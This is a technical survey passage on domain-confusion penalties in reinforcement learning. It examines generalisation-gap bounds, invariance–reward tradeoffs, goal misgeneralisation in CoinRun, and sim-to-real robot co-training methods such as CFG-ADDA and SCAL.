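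### Does hiding the level guarantee a small gap?

The theoretical reason to reduce level information is the upper bound that Garcin and colleagues give for the generalisation gap, with N training levels and returns that span a range of width D:

√( 2D² I(Z;L) / N )

If returns range from −1 to 1, D is 2. With 200 levels and 1 nat of level information, the formula gives a limit of √(2 × 4 × 1 / 200) = 0.2, a tenth of the possible range. Reducing the information by 20%, as separate networks did in PPO, would lower the limit only to 0.18.

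The bound cannot be right as stated, because measured gaps can exceed it. Features can hold at most ln 200, or 5.30 nats, of information about which of 200 levels the agent is in. In Heist, an episode's return is either 0 or 10. Subtracting 5 from every return gives a range from −5 to 5 without changing the gap, so D is 10 and the bound is at most 2.3. But the PPO agents in *DRED* averaged 8.0 on Heist's training levels and 2.9 on new ones, a gap of 5.1.

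The problem is that the formula uses a different kind of information from the theorem behind it. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data is at most

√( 2σ² I(S;W) / n )

Here S is the whole training set of n examples, W is the model the algorithm learned from it, and σ is at most half the range of possible losses. I(S;W) measures how much the model depends on which examples were in the training set. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) applied this theorem to reinforcement learning, with levels as the examples and the learned policy as W.

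Garcin and colleagues replace that quantity with I(Z;L), which measures how much information the agent's features carry at a given moment about which training level it is in. The two quantities can differ greatly, because a policy may have memorised hundreds of facts about its training set while its features at any moment contain little information about the current level.

For example, in a simple game, each level has its own wallpaper and lasts two steps. One step shows a sign pointing left and the other shows a sign pointing right, in an order chosen at random for each level. A counter shows which step it is, and the agent earns a point each time it goes the way the sign points. Suppose the encoder has ignored the signs and memorised the order for each of 200 wallpapers, so that its only feature is the memorised direction for the current step.

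In every training level, this feature is left once and right once, so it carries no information about the level and I(Z;L) is zero. The agent scores 2 on every training level but has to guess on a new wallpaper, where it averages 1. The gap is therefore 1, although the formula based on I(Z;L) allows none. The original theorem does allow this gap, because the encoder has memorised at least 200 bits (139 nats) about its training set, and with σ equal to 1 the theorem's bound is then at least 1.18.

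An encoder that read the signs properly would output exactly the same features on the training levels as the memorising encoder. Neither a discriminator nor a fresh probe could use those features to distinguish the two, because the memorisation happens inside the encoder, before the features are output. The difference would show only on new levels. Features that contain little information about the level may still accompany good generalisation, as the correlation in *DRED* suggests, but they do not guarantee it.

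Bertran and colleagues tried to discourage this kind of memorisation by changing how the agent collects data. In CoinRun, the game they used, an agent that recognises a level can take a running jump because it remembers that the landing point is safe. It may recognise the level from its background or from its events, for instance if only that level has two enemies before the first platform. Their method divides the training levels into groups and trains a separate policy for each group on shared features. The average of these policies then plays all the levels, so a trick that works in only one group has less influence on the data.

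With 500 training levels, the method raised the average test score from 7.47 to 8.23 out of 10, while an agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.05. The training score fell slightly, from 9.74 to 9.54. The method improved the test score without a discriminator or any direct measure of what information the features contain.

### Cues that every training level shares

A confusion penalty compares training levels with one another, so it cannot detect a misleading cue that they all share. In CoinRun, for example, the agent earns its only reward by reaching a gold coin, which is always at the end of the level. The agent could learn to go to the coin, or to run to the end and ignore the coin. Either rule would earn it the full reward in every training level.

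The coin is in the same position relative to the end of the level in every training level, so neither a discriminator with 200 labels nor a Wasserstein critic can use that position to tell levels apart. The order discriminator also cannot detect anything that stays constant throughout an episode, and it does not push the encoder to favor the coin over the end of the level, because both come into view late. In the CoinRun agents measured for *DRED*, a linear classifier identified the level in 22.3% of observations. A penalty could reduce that figure to chance without making the agent pursue the coin itself.

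If the coin were on a ledge halfway along a new level, an agent that had learned to run to the end would jump over the obstacles competently but run past the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The penalty might even favour the wrong rule, which is to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. An agent that seeks the coin needs features that record the coin's position on the screen, and the coin's height may vary from level to level. An agent that runs to the end does not need the coin's position. An encoder that omits it would reveal slightly less about the level and so receive a lower penalty.

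Moving the coin in some training levels would help, but because of the rewards rather than the penalty. If the coin were somewhere else in 10 of the 200 levels, running to the end would fail in those ten, so the agent would have a reason to look for the coin. However, whether the coin is at the end would then carry 0.29 bits of information about the level, and the penalty would push the encoder to hide it. If the ten levels were instead an unrewarded target domain, as in WAPPO, the encoder would still be pushed to hide the difference, but no reward would show the agent that the coin is the goal.

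The same limit applies to changes in appearance. DARL's four training backgrounds were all still images, so its discriminator could not penalise features that work only when the background stays still. DARL handled moving backgrounds better than SAC, but the penalty had not trained it to ignore movement.

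## When does hiding the level cost reward?

A domain-confusion penalty can work as intended and still lower the agent's score when the information that identifies the level is also information the agent needs to choose its actions.

### A door on the left or on the right

Suppose an agent earns one point for leaving a room by its only door. The door is on the left in 90% of visits to level A and 10% of visits to level B, and on the right otherwise. The agent can see the door, so it could earn the point on every visit.

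Now suppose a penalty has given the features the same distribution in both levels. The policy network acts on the features alone, so it goes left on the same share q of visits in each level. The agent should go left on 90% of its visits to level A and 10% of its visits to level B, so it must be wrong on at least |0.9 − q| of visits to A and |q − 0.1| of visits to B. These error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any q. If the agent visits the levels equally often, its average success is at most 60%, where 100% was possible.

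Reaching even 60% requires an unusual encoder. It could, for example, give 44% of the left doors in level A the features of a right door, and 44% of the right doors in level B the features of a left door. To do this, it would have to detect the level from something else, such as the colour of the walls. An encoder that treats doors the same way in both levels can match the two distributions only by giving left and right doors the same features. The agent then has to guess, and is right half the time.

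If the door is on the left in 55% of visits to level A and 45% of visits to level B, the error rates add up to at least 10%, so the average error is at least 5%. The door's position now carries only 0.007 bits of information about the level, down from 0.53 bits. But an encoder that treats doors the same way in both levels would still have to hide the door entirely to remove this information.

The same calculation applies to the bomb in Ninja, which lies ahead in 75% of steps in one level and 25% in the other. If the agent should jump only when there is a bomb, an agent whose features hide the level completely would choose wrongly in at least 25% of steps on average. With many levels, the average error is at least the average distance between each level's share of left doors and the median share. If those shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average error is at least 25%.

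Most penalties leave some level information in the features, and a short argument covers this case too. Imagine an observer who guesses level A whenever the agent goes left and level B whenever it goes right. If the agent always chose correctly, the observer would be right 90% of the time. Each wrong choice can spoil at most one guess, so an agent with an average error of e leaves the observer right at least 90% − e of the time. A discriminator could make the same guesses from the features, since the features determine the action. Therefore

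average error ≥ 90% − accuracy of the best possible discriminator

If the best discriminator is right 75% of the time, the agent must fail on at least 15% of its visits. Below 90% accuracy, each percentage point of accuracy the penalty removes raises the agent's minimum failure rate by one point. The formula uses the accuracy of the best possible discriminator, though, and the one used in training may be much weaker.

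### The general lower bound

Zhao and Gordon proved the result for complete alignment in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), which studies decisions about people. If a classifier gives positive decisions equally often to two groups, its error rates in those groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of positive cases. In the door example, the groups are levels and the positive cases are left doors.

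Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a version for partly aligned features. Let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates in the source and target domains, Y the correct label and Z the features. Then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T) ]²

where d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits. The first distance compares how often each label is correct in the two domains, and the second compares the features. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second. Its proof also assumes that there are two labels, that the observation determines the correct one, and that one classifier reads the features from both domains. Giving each domain its own encoder doesn't avoid the bound.

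For an agent, the label corresponds to the best action, and the error rate is the share of visits on which the agent chooses another action. The more the domains differ in how often each action is best, the more the features must differ for the agent to act well in both. If the features are fully aligned, reducing the source error below a certain point can only raise the target error.

The formula gives a lower bound that is often far below the true minimum. For fully aligned features in the 90% and 10% example, it guarantees that the two error rates add up to at least 0.27, but the true minimum is 0.8. For 55% and 45%, the bound is 0.004 and the true minimum is 0.1. A bound close to zero is therefore not evidence that alignment is harmless.

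*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) extends the formula to any number of labels, and so to agents with more than two actions. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a similar result for continuous outputs such as steering angles. If predictions have the same distribution in two groups, the two average absolute errors add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of correct answers. For example, if a car should always steer 5 degrees left in one domain and 5 degrees right in the other, the two average errors add up to at least 10 degrees.

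These theorems concern how often the agent chooses a wrong action, which may not reduce its reward much. Suppose a wrong door adds ten steps to the path to a reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each mistake then reduces the discounted reward by about 10%, so an error rate of 40% reduces the average by about 4%. If the wrong door ends the episode without a reward, the same error rate reduces the average by 40%. The theorems also assume that the mixture of situations is fixed, but an agent's own choices affect which situations it meets.

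### Perfect alignment of the wrong states

Zhao and colleagues show that a lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee success. In their example, each observation is a single number x. In the source domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 if x is above −½. In the target domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 if x is below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 only when x is between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains.

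If the encoder adds 1 to every source observation and subtracts 1 from every target observation, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the label 1 is now correct above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any answer that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always add up to 1, and a classifier that makes no errors in the source is wrong about every target observation.

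Both labels are equally common in both domains, so the lower bound is zero and the failure comes entirely from matching the wrong observations. An encoder that replaced each target observation x with 2 − x would align the domains just as well, and the source classifier would be right every time. Without target labels, the control loss and the discriminator can't be used to distinguish this encoder from the harmful one. In cartpole, an encoder would make the same kind of mistake as the harmful one if it matched left-leaning poles with right-leaning ones.

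Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the target error. It resembles the bound that motivates gradient reversal, but its last term is the average difference between the domains' correct labels for the same features. In the example, the harmful encoder reduces the source error and the distance between the domains to zero but leaves this last term at its maximum of 1.

They then trained digit classifiers with gradient reversal on four pairs of datasets in which the digits had different frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, even though source accuracy kept improving. Their theory predicts this decline if alignment goes too far. But instability or an increasing number of wrong matches could also produce it, so the experiment does not identify the cause.

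### Lost information and missing overlap

An encoder can also discard the wrong part of an observation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two variables, which could be the side a door is on and the side a lamp is on. The lamp is always on the opposite side from the door in the source domain and always on the same side in the target domain. In both domains, each object is on the left in half of the observations, and the encoder can keep only one object's side.

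If the encoder keeps the door's position, the agent succeeds in both domains. If it keeps the lamp's position instead, the agent can learn to walk away from the lamp, which always works in the source but never in the target. Both encoders have perfect source scores and perfectly aligned features. The full observations are enough to determine the correct action in both domains, but the lamp's position alone indicates opposite actions in the source and the target.

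Johansson and colleagues call the resulting extra target error "excess information loss", which can't be measured without target labels. It is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the observation can be recovered from the features. They suggest encouraging invertibility by training the features to reconstruct the observation. However, features that reconstruct the whole observation also retain the wallpaper, so this remedy works against the penalty.

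The lamp example is unsolvable without further assumptions because no observation occurs in both domains. In the door example, if levels A and B look alike apart from the door's position, they contain the same observations and differ only in how often each occurs. An agent trained in A alone would already know what to do in B, although it would have had less practice with right doors. Matching the frequencies in this case can do harm without offering any benefit.

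Johansson and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits, and they removed more and more digits from the target. Ordinary training on the source should work well, because the target contains nothing new. A classifier trained with gradient reversal became steadily worse as they removed digits. When they also blended photographs into the target digits, the penalty helped while the digit frequencies were similar, but as the frequencies diverged it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

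The features still contained most of the information a classifier needed. When Johansson and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on target labels, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target images. The penalty had mainly changed which features went with which digit. An agent might therefore recover if it can learn from target rewards, but it cannot if it receives only unlabelled target images.

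### What must the best features reveal?

Garcin and colleagues give a reinforcement learning counterpart to these results. Let μ(z) be how often a feature value z occurs across all training levels, and μ(z | c) how often it occurs in level c. Garcin and colleagues prove that I(Z;L) is greater than zero if observations carry some information about the level and if, for at least one feature value and one level,

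μ(z | c) ≠ μ(z)

The lemma follows directly from the definition of mutual information, and becomes informative when applied to the features of an ideal policy.

The agent that inspects parts on an assembly line needs features with only two values to support the best policy, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These features ignore the shapes of the parts, the number of parts and everything else that could help the agent memorise a level. But if 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, "reject" must occur three times as often in the second. If the two levels are equally common, the features contain 0.047 bits of information about the level. Garcin and colleagues call such information irreducible.

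The lemma shows that the best policy's features cannot reach zero when levels differ in how often they require each action. An encoder can still reach zero by outputting the same features for every observation, since those features reveal nothing about the level. By the door argument, an agent whose features completely hid which of these two levels it was in would misjudge at least 10% of parts on average.

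The rewards also influence which mistakes the agent makes. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early, but rejecting a good one does not, so an agent with aligned features would probably learn to reject too many parts. If it rejected 30% of parts in both levels, 20% of all parts in the cleaner level would be good parts it threw away.

Procgen's Maze is likely to be a more severe case. Each training level is a single fixed maze, so the position of the goal affects how often the agent should move in each direction. In Ninja, the goal is always to the right, so the most common action is the same in every level. A penalty that uses levels as labels is therefore likely to remove more of the information the agent needs in Maze than in Ninja.

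### Correcting the frequencies

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) summarises the problem as "invariance hurts adaptability". An encoder that keeps strictly more information than another makes the domains at least as easy to separate, but the best classifier using its features has an error at least as low. Removing information helps only if the benefit of bringing the domains closer exceeds the increase in the best classifier's error, and checking this would require labels from the target domain.

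Weighting the examples can avoid part of the conflict. In the door example, a left door in level A should get a weight of 1/9, because left doors are nine times as common there as in B. A right door in A should get a weight of 9. The weighted examples from A then contain 10% left doors, as B does, so the door's position no longer helps the discriminator tell the levels apart. The encoder can keep the door's position while the penalty removes the wall colour.

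Tachet des Combes and colleagues show how to estimate such weights without target labels. Their method assumes conditional alignment, which means that features of observations with the same correct label have the same distribution in both domains. A perfect classifier can meet this condition even when label frequencies differ between the domains, so requiring conditional alignment does not rule out good performance, whereas requiring marginal alignment can.

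Suppose the current policy chooses the correct door 90% of the time, wherever the door is. In level B, it then goes left on 18% of visits. In level A, it goes left at a left door on 81% of visits and at a right door on 1%. The corresponding shares for going right are 9% and 9%. The weights w_L and w_R for left and right doors must satisfy

0.81 w_L + 0.01 w_R = 0.18

0.09 w_L + 0.09 w_R = 0.82

The solution is w_L = 1/9 and w_R = 9, which are exactly the weights needed. This correction improved three adversarial methods on image classification tasks, and it helped most where the label frequencies differed most. But a reinforcement learning agent has no correct labels, even in its source domain. It would have to use the choices of a trained policy instead, and these are unreliable early in training.

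### When the right action depends on the domain

Weighting assumes that the same situation calls for the same action in every domain, which can be false when the physics differs between domains. In *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Dunion and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot arm that must move a cube to a target. The arm should lift the cube if the table has high friction, but push it if the cube is too heavy to lift. These situations can look the same before the arm touches anything.

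If one domain always requires lifting and another always requires pushing, no policy using fully aligned features can choose correctly more than half the time on average, because its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 1. Even matching corresponding states perfectly does not help.

Yu and colleagues' agent therefore works out the physics during the episode. A network summarises the states, actions and rewards so far, and the policy uses this summary and the current state to choose actions. The agent first tries to lift the cube and changes its approach if that fails. A confusion penalty on the summary would remove the information the agent needs to adapt in this way.

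However, the agent does not need every detail of the physics. Two high-friction tables both call for lifting, even if their friction differs, so Yu and colleagues trained the summary to separate successful from unsuccessful behaviour, not just one setting from another. In tasks moderately outside the training range, this raised the success rate of one algorithm from 31% to 56% and of another from 49% to 57%. The results varied widely over five seeds, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points. Every agent in the comparison inferred something about its setting, so the experiment does not show how well a policy without any domain information would do.

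*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a physical robot that pushed boxes of different weights over surfaces with different friction. When the boxes' centre of mass did not vary, all the policies trained with information about these properties beat a policy trained without it. When the centre of mass varied, the advantage grew for most of them, but one did worse than the policy trained without the information.

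Extra information can also harm a policy that uses it badly. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) trained cartpole agents with one pole mass and tested them with others. Under one scaling of the mass input, nearly all test values were larger than the training value of 1. A network that received the mass as an extra input then failed to generalise at all, and a more specialised network did worse than one that ignored the mass. Both networks that used the mass did significantly better when the scale was chosen for the heaviest poles.

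Different physics does not always require different behaviour, either. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) notes that gradual changes in gravity or motor strength usually change the best policy only gradually, so one robust policy often works across the range. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated hopper could cope with different masses by hopping forward, and their method brought no clear gain. When the agent controlled a four-legged body with some legs disabled, it sometimes had to switch from rolling to walking. In the hardest of those tests, their method raised one algorithm's average return from 1,048 to 2,131.

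### Working out which level one is in

Even when the observation fully determines the right action, an agent with limited training may not have learned to interpret it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

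Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent does not observe the full state. Here, the agent does not know which of the environments consistent with its training it is in. Each episode takes place in a single one of these environments, drawn at random according to how plausible it is. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average score in this imaginary problem equals its expected score at test time.

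The best policy for such a problem generally depends on what has happened so far, because each outcome is evidence about the environment. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing its category until it answers correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent treats the task as fully observed and gives the same answer every time, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats that guess until the episode ends.

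Suppose there are two categories, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and an episode allows 20 guesses. Always guessing the likelier category loses 4 points on average, while switching to the other after a mistake loses 0.2. A policy without memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here it guesses the likelier category two thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 points on average.

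This argument suggests that hiding the level can harm an agent with memory. Suppose the agent tries a door, finds it locked and records this in its features. If different doors are locked in different training levels, the record helps a discriminator identify the level. A strong penalty would push the encoder to erase the record, and the agent might then try the same door again. An agent that sees only the current observation has no such record, so it cannot adapt in this way even without the penalty.

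Experiments with LEEP, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, test only part of the argument. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random selections of levels and penalises each policy for differing from their combination. The combined policy keeps every action that at least one of the four favours. In Procgen's Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, and in BigFish it scored about the same. With only 50 training mazes, PPO finished with a lower test score than its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Because the combined policy has no memory, these results support acting less rigidly when uncertain, but they do not show that agents benefit from identifying the level.

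Hiding the level need not reduce reward if a single policy is best in every environment the agent might be in, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it faces. A policy that is best in only most of them doesn't guarantee this, because it can do very badly in the rest.

### How small must the penalty weight be?

A true block MDP falls under that exception because its domains differ only in appearance. If the agent also visits each state equally often in every domain, then each action is also optimal equally often across domains, and the lower bound is zero. A perfect encoder can then hide the domain without losing any reward. The DARL experiments come close to this case.

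Where visits do not match, keeping the penalty weight small may limit the loss of reward. In the earlier example, the door is on the left in 90% of visits to level A and 10% of visits to level B. If the agent receives its point in both levels, and training maximises the average score minus λ times the level information in bits, as measured by a perfect discriminator, the best trade-off is as follows:

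| Penalty weight λ | Average success | Level information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 0 |

At first, making an additional 1% of choices wrong removes about 0.032 bits of level information and lowers the reward by 0.01 points. This is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.32. Below that weight, the encoder keeps the door's position but still discards the colour of the walls, because doing so doesn't lower the reward. In this idealised case, a small weight therefore removes irrelevant details without making control worse.

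The threshold depends on how much reward is at stake. If the correct door were worth only a tenth of a point, a weight above 0.032 would begin to blur the door's position in the features. Details that matter only occasionally are therefore the most vulnerable. The calculation also assumes that the agent has learned to use the door. Early in training it has not, so the control loss does not push the encoder to keep the door's position, and even a modest penalty could remove it before the agent learns its value. Raising λ gradually reduces this risk.

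A small weight gives much less protection if only level A provides rewards, as in WAPPO's setting. The encoder can then represent every door in A correctly and most of the right-hand doors in B as left-hand doors. This aligns the two levels' features completely and loses no reward in A, so at any positive weight this encoder has a lower loss than one that represents every door correctly. The agent succeeds on every visit to A and on at most 20% of visits to B. A smaller weight may slow training towards this encoder, but it does not change which encoder has the lowest loss.

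### When is the penalty safe?

Within the domains used in training, complete alignment is safe if three conditions hold together:

- The same underlying state calls for the same action in every domain.
- Under the agent's current policy, the situations that call for each action are equally common in every domain.
- The encoder gives matching features to states that call for the same action, and does not merely match the overall distributions.

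The second condition can hold at the start of training and fail later, for example when an improving agent is compared with a fixed buffer of target images. The third condition needs evidence that a discriminator cannot supply by itself, such as rewards in every domain, paired observations, or the true state as an extra input to the discriminator.

If only the second condition fails, providing rewards in every domain and using a small penalty weight can limit the loss of reward, and weighting the examples may eliminate it. If the first condition fails, the features must keep the information that distinguishes domains requiring different actions. The penalty can still remove other differences, but only if its labels group together the domains where the agent should act the same way.

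## Does it help to keep some domain information?

In the earlier example, a box slides less far on a real table than in simulation. A robot trained on both real and simulated demonstrations needs features that are similar enough across the two domains for the simulated examples to help on the real table, but different enough for it to push harder there. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, by Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), examines whether one set of features can meet both requirements.

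### Disjoint, partly aligned and overlapping features

The robots in this study use diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until a sequence of arm movements remains. At each step, a network predicts how to change the noisy movements. In co-training, the real demonstrations' loss has weight w and the simulated demonstrations' loss has weight 1 − w. Lei and colleagues show that the ideal network then averages the predictions of a purely real and a purely simulated policy. The real policy's share is

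w p_real / ( w p_real + (1 − w) p_sim )

where p_real and p_sim measure how densely each domain's training examples surround the current features and noisy movements.

Suppose w is 0.1 and the robot is looking at the real table. Early in the process the movements are almost pure noise, so the features largely determine the densities. Three cases are possible:

- **Disjoint features.** No simulated examples are nearby, so the real share is 1. The robot pushes hard enough but learns nothing from simulation.
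- **Partly aligned features.** If simulated examples are a twentieth as dense as real ones, the real share is 0.69. Real demonstrations dominate, and simulated ones still contribute.
- **Overlapping features.** Both densities are equal, so the real share is 0.1. An ideal policy would choose the weak simulated push nine times out of ten.

Lei and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 source examples, and set the distance between the domains by hand. An intermediate distance gave the best predictions, even for inputs outside the range of the target examples. The distance explained about half of the variation in error, and w explained about a fifth.

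### What happened in the robot experiments?

The robot tasks were assembling nuts, hanging up a mug and clearing a mug away. For each task, the researchers collected 50 human demonstrations in the target domain. They used software to expand another 50 demonstrations into about 3,000 simulated trajectories for the source domain. The target was either a real robot or a second simulator that differed from the source simulator in appearance, physics (mass, friction and object size) or both.

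Co-training without an alignment penalty brought the two domains' features together when w was in a suitable range. The features overlapped in two-dimensional plots, but a two-layer probe identified the domain with about 100% accuracy on held-out data in every setting.

Policies with more closely aligned features usually succeeded more often. The correlation between alignment and success was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although one of the two correlation measures sometimes fell to about 0.4. Lei and colleagues measured alignment by the Wasserstein distance after normalising each domain's features separately. If that step subtracts each domain's average, the distance ignores any constant offset between the domains, so a probe could use the offset to identify the domains perfectly even when the measured alignment is close.

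The researchers varied alignment by changing w, which also changes how much the policy imitates each domain, so the correlation does not show that alignment caused the success. To test this more directly, they trained the encoder to help a discriminator rather than fool it, and success fell in all three tasks.

| Task | Co-training | Encoder trained to separate the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.85 | 0.79 |
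| Mug clean-up | 0.44 | 0.415 |
| Mug hanging | 0.27 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Each figure comes from 200 trials, so the average drop is about two standard errors. A probe could already identify the domain almost perfectly, so separation can have added very little domain information. The drop more likely comes from the greater distance between the domains' features, which mutual information does not measure.

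When only the physics differed, the correlation was sometimes negative. In nut assembly and mug clean-up, policies even did worse in this setting than when both physics and appearance differed. Lei and colleagues suggest that the policy could not easily distinguish two similar-looking environments and so failed to adapt its actions. But the probe was nearly perfect here too, so if their explanation is right, the features contained the information and the policy network used it poorly.

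The researchers also varied the penalty weight on an adversarial discriminator. A weight of 0.05 brought the domains closer together while preserving their differences. A weight of 0.5 suppressed the differences, and closer alignment was then associated with lower success. Overall, success followed an inverted U as alignment increased, with the best policies between full separation and full overlap.

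### Hiding the domain and then supplying it

The paper's own method, CFG-ADDA, combines a confusion penalty with an explicit domain label. The penalty trains the encoder to hide whether an image is simulated or real. The policy network receives both the encoder's features and the label. The discriminator does not receive the label, so the penalty does not act on it.

During training, the method blanks the label in 20% of examples, and the network learns to act with or without it. At test time, the robot combines its two predictions:

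(1 + g) × prediction with label − g × prediction without label

When the guidance scale g is 0, the robot uses only the prediction made with the label "real". At g = −0.5, it uses the average of that prediction and the one made without a label. The unlabelled prediction draws on both domains, so a negative g lets the robot use more of what it learned in simulation.

Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the penalty. The printed algorithm adds the discriminator's ordinary loss to the imitation loss and has no gradient reversal step. Implemented as printed, it would give the encoder either no adversarial gradient or one that separates the domains. The accompanying text refers to reversed gradients, so the step is probably missing only from the printed algorithm.

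On the real robot, Lei and colleagues ran 30 trials of every method for each combination of three tasks and three values of w. Their reported averages use only the best value of w for each task. The last column below averages all nine combinations.

| Method | Best w for each task | All nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain co-training | 15.3/30 | 11.6/30 |
| Optimal transport | 14.3/30 | 11.7/30 |
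| Adversarial penalty | 14.3/30 | 11.4/30 |
| Domain label | 15.3/30 | 12.1/30 |
| Penalty and label, g = 0 | 18.7/30 | 15.7/30 |
| Penalty and label, g = −0.5 | 21.0/30 | 16.3/30 |

Choosing the best of three results would raise an average score of 11.6 to about 13.8 even if w made no difference. The combined method still did better without this selection, succeeding in 147 of 270 trials over all nine combinations, compared with 104 for plain co-training. The difference is nearly four standard errors, which accounts for chance in the trials but not variation between training runs. The method's success rate is about 74% in the paper's text but 21 out of 30, or 70%, in its table.

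The penalty seems to have helped only when the policy could still learn the domain from a label. Adding the penalty changed the number of successes from 104 to 103 without the label, and from 109 to 141 with the label and g = 0. The difference between these two effects is about two standard errors, so it needs replication. The further rise from 141 to 147 with g = −0.5 could easily be due to chance.

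Lei and colleagues left out the sampling of similar trajectories that Cheng and colleagues' method depends on, so the optimal-transport result does not fairly represent that method.

### Giving the discriminator the true state

A domain label helps the policy choose the right action, but the discriminator still compares overall feature distributions. State-Conditional Adversarial Learning (SCAL), by Liu and Cao, instead gives the discriminator the true state, so the encoder does not have to hide how often each situation occurs. The discriminator can also detect when the features for left-leaning and right-leaning poles are swapped in one domain, because a left-leaning pole would then have different features in the two domains.

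For the simulated racing car, training works as follows:

1. Estimate how common each state is in the source data and in the target data.
2. Train the discriminator to identify the domain from pairs of features and states.
3. Let the current policy drive in the source domain, and record the expert's action for the states it reaches.
4. Update the encoder and policy network to imitate the expert while lowering the discriminator's log-odds for the source.

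Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training converges. Collecting expert answers for the learner's own states, a technique called DAgger, teaches the car to recover from its mistakes.

The penalty in step 4 averages over source images only. Because the source and target share one encoder, the divergence between their features also depends on how the encoder maps target images, but the update omits that part of the gradient. WAPPO's two-sided loss includes both the source and target parts.

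The theory behind SCAL bounds the imitation error in the target domain, J_T, in terms of the error in the source domain, J_S:

J_T ≤ J_S + α √( (2γ / (1 − γ)) (L + σ) )

Here α is the largest possible error and γ is the discount factor. L is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two domains' features for the same state, and σ is the corresponding divergence between the raw images. Training can reduce L but not σ, which doesn't depend on the encoder. If a source image can never occur in the target domain, as with two tracks in completely different scenery, σ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

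Liu and Cao argue that normalising the inputs keeps σ small, but their calculation assumes that observations are linear functions of the state plus Gaussian noise. Normalising the brightness of two different landscapes does not make their images overlap.

The bound does not actually need σ. The policy's error depends on an image only through its features, so features can replace images throughout the proof, which then gives

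J_T ≤ J_S + α √( 2L / (1 − γ) )

This version is consistent with another result in the paper, that perfect conditional alignment makes the two errors equal. It still requires a very small L. With γ = 0.99, L must be at most 0.00005 nats to guarantee a gap below a tenth of α.

The driving experiments give more practical support. Liu and Cao trained 20 agents in different source domains until each imitated the expert almost perfectly there. The estimated divergence L correlated strongly with how badly each agent imitated the expert in the target domain and with how soon it failed.

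In the path-tracking test, SCAL matched or beat agents trained with expert help in the target domain. The test used between 128 and 2,048 target images and three distributions of states, with five runs of each combination, and the result held for all three distributions. The score was the longest drive without a collision, so it may hide unstable training. According to the paper, the method is highly sensitive to the learning rates, which need careful tuning for each problem.

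Target images from a slow car could support a racing policy partly because the state does not include speed. The state consists of the car's heading error, its distance from the centre line and the track's curvature at three points, and the policy receives the car's velocity as a separate input. A slow car can therefore supply images of states that a racing car also reaches.

The method needs the true state for every target image, but not the right action. It also assumes that both domains have the same physics.

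### Weighting examples instead of features

Without true states, the discriminator can still compare similar mixtures of situations if the source examples have suitable weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues put the weights into the discriminator's loss:

L_D = −E_S[ w_y log D(z) ] − E_T[ log(1 − D(z)) ]

Here w_y is the weight for the correct label y, such as 1/9 for left doors and 9 for right doors in the earlier example. The method re-estimates the weights after each pass through the data and averages them with the previous ones.

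If the features for each correct label have the same distribution in both domains, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's highest source error on any label. For a classifier with at most 2% error on every label in the source, the two errors would total at most 4%, a bound that marginal alignment does not guarantee.

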